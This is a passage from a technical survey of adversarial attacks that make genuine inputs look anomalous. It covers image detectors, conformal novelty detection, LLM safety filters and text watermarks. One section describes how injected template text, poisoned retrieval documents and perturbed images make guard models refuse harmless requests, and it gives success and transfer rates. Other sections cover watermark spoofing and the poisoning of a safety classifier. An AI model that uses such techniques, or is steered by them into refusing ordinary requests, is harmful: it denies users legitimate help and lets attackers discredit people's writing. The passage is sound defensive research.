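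ATOM trains on attacked versions of unfamiliar images, so it partly resists attacks that make unfamiliar images look ordinary. But it is nearly as vulnerable as an unprotected detector to the reverse attack, which makes ordinary images look unfamiliar. ACET, a training method from 2019, has the same weakness. A LiDAR defence tested only against ghost objects could likewise fail when an attacker makes real objects look fake.

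*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATD and also considered attacks on normal and abnormal images at once. Attacking both effectively doubles the budget, because the two kinds of image can move towards each other. Under these attacks, even HALO's average AUC falls to 0.62.

HALO protects ordinary images by training the classifier f to minimise

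CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

along with a further term that limits the loss of accuracy. CE penalises wrong labels. KL measures how much the classifier's probabilities change, and the maximum is over all changes within the budget, which the training approximates by attacking each image. A similar expression covers unfamiliar images and pushes their probabilities towards an even spread.

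HALO's protection makes it worse at detecting anomalies when there is no attack. It ranks an ordinary image as more anomalous than an unfamiliar one 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for plain outlier exposure. At the same false positive rate, HALO would therefore usually miss more unfamiliar images.

This drawback may be avoidable. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also trained small classifiers on points in a plane, with two ordinary regions and two unfamiliar ones spaced so that no allowed change could make them overlap. Training on attacks against only one kind of region left the other kind vulnerable, but training on both gave perfect results. In real images, the gaps between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs may not be wide enough for this to work.

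### A guarantee on false discoveries

Novelty detection picks the abnormal samples out of a large batch, for example the fraudulent payments among a day's card transactions. Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee. The designer sets aside calibration samples known to be normal, gives each an abnormality score, and compares every new sample j with them:

pⱼ = (1 + number of calibration samples scoring higher than j) / (1 + number of calibration samples).

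With 1,000 calibration samples, a payment that scores above all of them has a p-value of 1/1,001. Given m new samples, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags the R samples with the smallest p-values, where R is the largest number for which the R-th smallest p-value is at most αR/m.

If V of the R flagged samples are normal, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of V/R, counting the ratio as zero when there are no flags. The procedure keeps the FDR at or below α, so with α = 0.1 no more than a tenth of the flags are wrong on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains that this works with any score function, as long as the genuine new samples follow the same distribution as the calibration samples. Such a guarantee would be useful to a LiDAR designer because, when ghosts are rare, only one in 735 of the flags from Shadow-Catcher's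 first stage might be correct.

Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these methods in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection*. Their attacker has a budget of mₐ normal samples to alter in the batch and leaves the calibration data unchanged. The attacker tries to keep each change small, but there is no limit on its size.

In their worst case, the attacker knows all the data, the algorithm and which samples are normal. For AdaDetect, one of the two methods, they proved that

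FDR ≤ α(m₀ − mₐ)/m + mₐ · E[1/max(R, 1)],

where m₀ is the number of normal samples in the batch and R is now the number of flags after the attack. The first term covers the untouched normal samples, for which the old guarantee still holds. The second assumes that the detector flags every altered sample. With 1,000 samples of which 900 are normal, α = 0.1, 200 altered samples and 300 flags, the bound is 0.07 + 0.67 = 0.74.

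The experiments came close to this worst case. The middle column gives their results on artificial data with 900 normal samples and 100 anomalies. The last column is simple arithmetic, the FDR if the detector flagged all the altered samples, all the anomalies and nothing else:

| Normal samples altered | Measured FDR | mₐ/(mₐ + 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
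| 50 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The values in the two columns are nearly equal, so almost every altered sample must have been flagged. The rise in the FDR mainly reflects how many samples the attacker altered and is a poor measure of how far each had to move.

A more realistic attacker sees only the detector's decisions on the batch and uses them to train a substitute detector. This attacker altered 200 samples and raised the FDR from 0.01–0.08 to 0.45–0.70 on four real data sets (card payments, space shuttle radiators, network connections and mammograms). With 10 altered samples, the FDR stayed between 0.07 and 0.10, at or below the target.

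The FDR guarantee limits the average share of flags that are false, but it does not protect any particular genuine input. An attacker who wants one customer's payment blocked needs to alter only that payment. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues calculate that with 100 anomalies in the batch, the guarantee survives one altered sample, so the FDR can stay within its limit even when the attack on that customer succeeds.

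Larger attacks also affect samples the attacker did not alter, because the p-value cut-off, αR/m, rises with the number of flagged samples, R. It rises from about 0.01 with 104 flags to 0.03 with 300, which makes an unaltered normal sample about three times as likely to be flagged. The higher cut-off probably also explains why the detector caught 98 percent of anomalies under attack in one experiment, compared with 55 percent without the attack. Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues suggest that the attack also pushed some anomalies over the boundary, but the attacker altered only normal samples in that experiment.

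*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) showed that directly changing even one test score can break the procedure's guarantee on the false discovery rate (FDR). When Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues repeated the attack on card payments, one altered p-value raised the FDR from 0.08 to 0.13, and twenty raised it to 0.31. The p-values chosen for alteration were about 0.99, which belong to the most ordinary payments in the batch. An attacker who had to alter the payments instead of the p-values would need to change them drastically.

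It is debatable whether flagging an altered sample is an error, since the sample no longer comes from the normal distribution and the test is statistically right to reject it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite view for images and criticises detectors that treat attacked ordinary images as unfamiliar. The answer depends on what happens after the flag. A bank can reasonably flag a tampered payment if it then phones the customer, but a car makes a serious mistake if it discards a real pedestrian because the sensor data was altered. Shadow-Catcher's second stage sensibly gives real objects under attack a separate label.

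### Harmless requests that a safety filter refuses

Many companies put a guard model in front of a language model to classify each request as safe or unsafe. Other language models are trained to refuse unsafe requests themselves. In both cases, a genuine input is a harmless request, and the features are whatever the network has learned to associate with harm. Most research on these filters is about jailbreaks, which get harmful requests accepted.

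Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attack that makes an LLM safeguard repeatedly refuse a user's harmless requests. They assumed that the attacker could add a short piece of text to the template that the user's software wraps around every request, for instance by exploiting a flaw in that software.

Two papers from 2026 changed how the attacker reaches the detector and how much the attacker can add or alter. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker adds one document per question to a collection that outsiders can edit, such as a wiki. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attacked guard models that check images together with text. The attacker slightly alters harmless pictures and publishes them without knowing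 what users will later ask about them.

| Attack | Budget | Attacker's knowledge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xiong and Mao, on Llama Guard 3 | 27–57 characters | the guard model's parameters | 82–99% |
| Zhang, Xiong and Mao, on GPT-4o | 16–21 characters | answers to queries | 12–16% |
| Li and colleagues, on nine language models | one document per question | nothing about the target system | 46–95% |
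| Shi and colleagues, on four image guard models | 8 steps of 255 per pixel value | the guard model's parameters | 70–81% |

Some of these attacks depend heavily on knowing the particular model. The text prepared for Llama Guard 3 also worked 66 percent of the time on its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7 percent on GPT-4o. The altered pictures worked only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time on guard models other than the one they were made for, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the models' different image-processing networks.

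The document attack transferred much better. Documents prepared with a small open model, Llama-3-8B, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83 percent of the questions in one data set. Li and colleagues attribute this to similar safety rules across companies. Their documents surround a harmless question with a made-up risk that many models have learned to avoid, so the attack does not depend on a quirk of one network, and keeping the model secret helps little. GPT-5.2, a stronger though no longer recent model, refused between 69 and 95 percent of questions across the three data sets, despite Zhang, Xiong and Mao's earlier suggestion that better reasoning makes models resistant.

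On one set of pictures, doubling the change allowed in the picture attack from 8 to 16 steps raised its success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision only from 78 to 83 percent. Most pictures evidently needed less than 8 steps, so tests at 1, 2 and 4 would better show how small a change is enough. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, though their measure of visible difference, which is 0 for identical pictures, was 0.21 at 8 steps and 0.31 at 16.

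The inserted text had somewhat less effect on longer requests. Similarly, harmless points already in a shadow dilute the effect of new ones on Shadow-Catcher's anomaly score.

Countermeasures either had a limited effect or made the detector less accurate. Smoothing the pictures before the check reduced the attack's success rate from 78 to 61 percent. For text, Zhang, Xiong and Mao found that some existing jailbreak defences lowered the success rate, but the guard model then caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and wrongly flagged more than 10 percent of harmless ones, even without an attack.

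Models can also refuse harmless requests for other reasons. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a set of harmless questions that models refuse because the search also returned harmful documents. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), the attacker corrupts the data used to update a safety classifier, so that the classifier flags most questions on a chosen subject such as molecular biology. This is a training-time attack, like older attacks that taught spam filters to reject ordinary mail.

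### Human writing with a machine's watermark

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. A detector with the secret key can find the pattern and attribute the text to the model. For this detector, the genuine input is a person's own writing, and a false positive attributes that writing to a machine.

In the well-known 2023 scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key divides the vocabulary into favoured and other words. The detector counts the favoured words G in a text of T words and computes

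z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where γ is the share of favoured words expected by chance. Suppose γ is 0.5, the threshold is z = 4, and a person has written 200 words of which 100 happen to be favoured. The standard deviation in the denominator is about 7.1, so the text needs 129 favoured words to be flagged. Someone who knew the lists could get there by replacing 29 words. An 800-word text with 400 favoured words would take 57 replacements, which is more words but only 7 percent of the text instead of 14.5. Length therefore makes the attack less conspicuous, whereas it protected requests to a safety filter.

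(This invented example treats the lists as fixed. In many versions each word's list depends on the word before it, so one replacement can also change the status of the next word.)

According to *MarkSec* (2026), false attribution, which researchers call spoofing, usually depends on first recovering how the watermark behaves. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that estimates a secret key from only a few samples of watermarked text. Other attacks imitate the watermark's pattern without recovering a key. *DITTO* (2025) trains the attacker's own model on the target model's output, and *RLSpoofer* (2026) learns from human texts paired with watermarked rewrites.

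Most of this work is closer to creating a fake object than to making a real one look fake. The attacker produces new text, perhaps false news, that the detector attributes to a trusted company's model. Discrediting a particular essay is harder because the altered version must still read like the author's essay. A rewriting attack such as *RLSpoofer* might do it, but it would change far more than a few words.

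Designers want watermarks to survive light editing so that users cannot easily remove them, but this can also let an attacker change a text's meaning while keeping its watermark. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which someone turned watermarked praise into harsh criticism, and the watermark score fell only from 0.95 to 0.85. The detector would still attribute the criticism to the model.

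### Adding points and changing every value

An injection budget limits how many new items, such as LiDAR points, characters or documents, an attacker can add, but leaves the attacker fairly free to choose each one. A perturbation budget lets the attacker change every value, but only slightly. The inputs an attacker can reach therefore differ greatly between the two.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to about 0.031. The reachable images form a 3,072-dimensional box around the original. Its corners are √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, from the original, roughly the same straight-line distance as changing three values from 0 to 1.

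Perturbation is powerful when thousands of values each matter a little, as in a hypothetical score that gives each of the 3,072 values a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every value by 0.031 in the most harmful direction changes that score by 0.96, while changing three values completely moves it by at most 0.03. Injection is better when a few items matter a lot, as in Shadow-Catcher's first stage, where one point in an otherwise empty shadow can take the score from 0 to 1.

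A perturbation budget would be almost useless to an attacker against Shadow-Catcher's second stage. If the attacker could shift every point in a scan by 2 centimetres but add none, an empty shadow would stay essentially empty, and its features would remain at zero clusters and zero points. A designer therefore cannot treat robustness to shifted points as evidence of robustness to injected points, or the reverse.

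Shadow-Catcher's reachable set lies in a plane because the second stage uses only two features. For a deep network, the allowed images form a simple box, but many nonlinear layers map that box to hundreds of features, and no simple equation describes the result. A two-dimensional plot of those features can show two groups overlapping even when they are well separated in a direction the plot omits.

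For such networks, the share of genuine inputs that an attacker can invalidate, V(B), has to be bounded from below and above. Each successful attack proves that an input can be invalidated, so experiments give a lower bound. An upper bound requires proof that no allowed change can invalidate a given input, which researchers call a certificate.

### Limiting how far one input can move a score

The simplest certificate limits the slope of the score. If g changes by at most L for each unit of distance in the input, an attacker needs a change of at least

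(τ − g(x)) / L

to get a genuine input x flagged. With L = 1, a threshold of 2 and a score of 0.5, the attacker must move the input by at least 1.5. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) cites work on one-class classifiers with L = 1, which learn what normal inputs look like without any abnormal examples. The cost follows from the same inequality. A score with a gentle slope cannot be low for a genuine input and high for an anomaly very close to it, so the detector has to miss some of the anomalies nearest to normal inputs or flag more normal ones.

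A detector can also add random noise to many copies of the input and use their median score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses this method in a detector called ROSS, in which a high score means an image looks ordinary. ROSS also measures how much the scores of the noisy copies vary, because ordinary images usually have steadier scores. If the median is above a level that 95 percent of ordinary images reach, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger for steadier scores.

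Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to withstand both attacks that make unfamiliar images look ordinary and attacks that make ordinary images look unfamiliar. They report improvements over earlier detectors of up to 0.40 in AUC, and point out that detectors such as PRO protect against only the first kind of attack. PRO, described in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), replaces an image's score with the lowest score found among slightly changed versions, which should make it harder for an unfamiliar image to pass as ordinary. But if an attacker has already lowered an ordinary image's score, PRO's search can lower it further.

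Adding more noise makes ROSS more robust to attack but less accurate when there is no attack. The noise level also determines how much robustness can be proved. By standard smoothing theory, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by a straight-line distance d, the new median lies between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) quantiles of the original scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are the 16th and 84th percentiles when d equals σ, which is a useful limit, but the attacks on CIFAR-10 allow d up to 1.74. With σ = 0.25, that is seven standard deviations, and the limits are practically the lowest and highest possible scores. Raising σ to 1.74 would obscure the image with noise. ROSS may still resist such attacks in practice, but smoothing theory can't guarantee that it will.

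Some certificates exclude invalidation attacks by assuming that the attacker cannot alter normal inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) relies on this assumption to prove a limit on the false positive rate of detectors that keep learning from their inputs. The limit holds wherever the attacker places the abnormal inputs. In 360 test runs, the attacker moved abnormal inputs up to 90 percent of the way towards normal ones, and the false positive rate never rose. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that an attacker cannot alter normal emails, but the assumption does not hold for a LiDAR scan.
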